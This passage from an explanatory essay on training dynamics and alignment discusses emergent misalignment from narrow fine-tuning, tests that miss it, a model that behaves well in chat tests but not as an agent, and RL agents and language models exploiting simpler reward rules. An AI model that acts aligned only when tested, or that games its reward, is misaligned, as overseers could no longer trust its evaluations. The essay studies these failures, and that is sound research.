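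Researchers have also looked for an alternative solution by changing the training procedure. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the step size. No run behaved clearly better on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. Training with these schedules did not reach an equally good narrow solution, though one may exist.

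Stopping training early is more promising. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Only two became generally misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did so with one seed. In those seven runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. A model can therefore show nearly narrow behaviour before it becomes generally misaligned, even without a penalty to keep its behaviour narrow.

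Different datasets may not lead to the same general solution. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets shared almost the same direction in their internal activity, with cosine similarities above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice in one model, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that emergent misalignment is sensitive to superficial properties of the data. Its experiments at first seemed to show that a few good examples could realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of this effect.

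### Objections and replies

Most degeneracy may be harmless, like the freedom to swap neurons or rescale queries and keys. A change in the LLC can be harmless too. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, the LLC estimates for agents that had learned to find a goal on a grid fell late in training, but the agents' behaviour hardly changed. So a low LLC by itself isn't a warning sign. But the argument about tests holds if even one free direction changes the function, and in the two-weight model exactly one does. No one knows what share of a large language model's free directions change its function.

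Broader tests might remove the differences that matter. They only need to cover enough inputs to separate the solutions that training is likely to reach. The penalty in the medical experiment shows that checking other subjects can also change what a model learns. With a weaker penalty, however, the tests missed misalignment in some models, which gave misaligned answers to the general questions only after the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights.

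Tests can also use the wrong format. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that good behaviour has to carry over to new scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and act) as well as to new situations. It cites an experiment in which training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent. Broader tests are worth having, but choosing them well requires some idea of what else the model could have learned, which requires understanding training.

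A third objection is that trial and error may be enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that machine learning reached its present capabilities with almost no theory of how internal structure affects generalisation, but they reply that steam engines also began with tinkering. As engineers raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations in Britain and France, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison makes their position plausible, but it can't show that AI will follow the same course.

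Some recent results support the objection. Li, Dai and colleagues predicted before fine-tuning which prompts would later produce harmful answers. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the harmful training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped up to 20 prompts at a time and used the best layer in each model, so predictions for single prompts would probably be less accurate. The method is useful for predicting where harm will spread, but it starts with data that researchers already know to be harmful, so it doesn't predict whether an ordinary dataset will teach a model something unwanted.

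The understanding that alignment needs may also be out of reach, in which case effort would be better spent on safeguards during deployment and on policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues grant that this is quite plausible, but they point to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features, each active only occasionally, and have found recognisable structure in large language models. They add that larger models might be easier to interpret. Measurements of weight space are less encouraging so far, since the ones in Pythia-1B gave no single LLC value for a component.

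Partial understanding could still be worth the effort. Attention patterns were an imperfect guide to which bracket rule a model had learned, but even an imperfect guide would help a developer choose which models to test further. Developers and policymakers can work on safeguards and policy before this dispute is settled.

### When the model shapes its own data

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives rewards and learns from the results. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. Because the model's actions affect which situations it encounters next, its policy partly determines what its training covers.

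Suppose an agent can reach its goal equally quickly through a left room or a right room. It goes right with probability a, and in the right room it makes a mistake with probability b. Each mistake carries a penalty of 1, so the average penalty is a·b, which is zero if the agent never goes right or never makes the mistake. The slope of this penalty with respect to b is a, so an agent that always goes left learns nothing about the right room. Its rewards are the same whether b is 0 or 1. If someone later closes the left room, an agent with b = 1 will make the mistake every time, while one with b = 0 never will. A developer can include examples from both rooms in a fixed dataset, but here the agent collects its own data, and by always going left it gets none from the right room.

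*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends Watanabe's free energy formula to this setting. It replaces the loss with the regret, the gap between a policy's average reward and the best achievable average. The recorded episodes may come from older policies, so the theory weights each one by how likely the policy being evaluated is to take the same actions, relative to the policy that produced the episode. For example, if an episode has a single choice, which the old policy made with probability 0.3 and the new one makes with probability 0.9, the episode counts three times. If the old policy never took an action, reweighting cannot be used to estimate what would have followed.

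The theorem also requires that no possible episode gives more total reward than the best policy gives on average from the same start. This holds if actions have fixed consequences and the network can represent a best policy. It can fail when outcomes are random. For example, if the best choice is a bet that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, a win gives 1, more than the average of 0.5.

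The experiments used a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward. Earlier work found that agents trained this way keep going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. This is an example of the first argument because the training data don't distinguish the two goals.

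In the new experiments, the cheese was in a random cell in some episodes, so only agents that went straight to it could earn the highest reward. Many runs still passed through simpler policies first. The table shows the average LLC estimates for 25 runs in which 60% of the episodes had a random cheese position.

| Stage | What the agent does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
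| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The regret fell and the LLC rose at each transition, as the theory predicts. If training stopped in the second stage, the agent would ignore cheese that was out of its way, even though it had been rewarded for reaching the cheese wherever it was. That fits the argument from simpler solutions, but more training removed the problem here. Under some settings that rewarded speed less strongly, agents skipped the second stage.

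As with the polygon networks, the results don't show that the posterior explains the order of the stages, and the paper leaves open exactly how the posterior relates to gradient descent.

The paper also suggests how the same preference might affect larger systems. Developers often train a reward model to imitate human judgements and then use it to train a language model. If "longer answers are better" fits the judgements almost as well as a real measure of quality, the reward model may learn the simpler rule, and the language model will then learn to exploit it. Similarly, an agent that trains in many environments might learn to gather resources everywhere, because that is simpler than learning a separate strategy for each environment. These are conjectures, since the paper estimates LLCs only for the mice.

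Wang and Murfet propose patterning as a way to make unwanted solutions less favourable, but they caution that simply filtering a pattern out of the data may not remove it. Patterning would be harder in reinforcement learning, because changing the data changes the agent, which then collects different data. Developers would have to measure the effect again as training went on.
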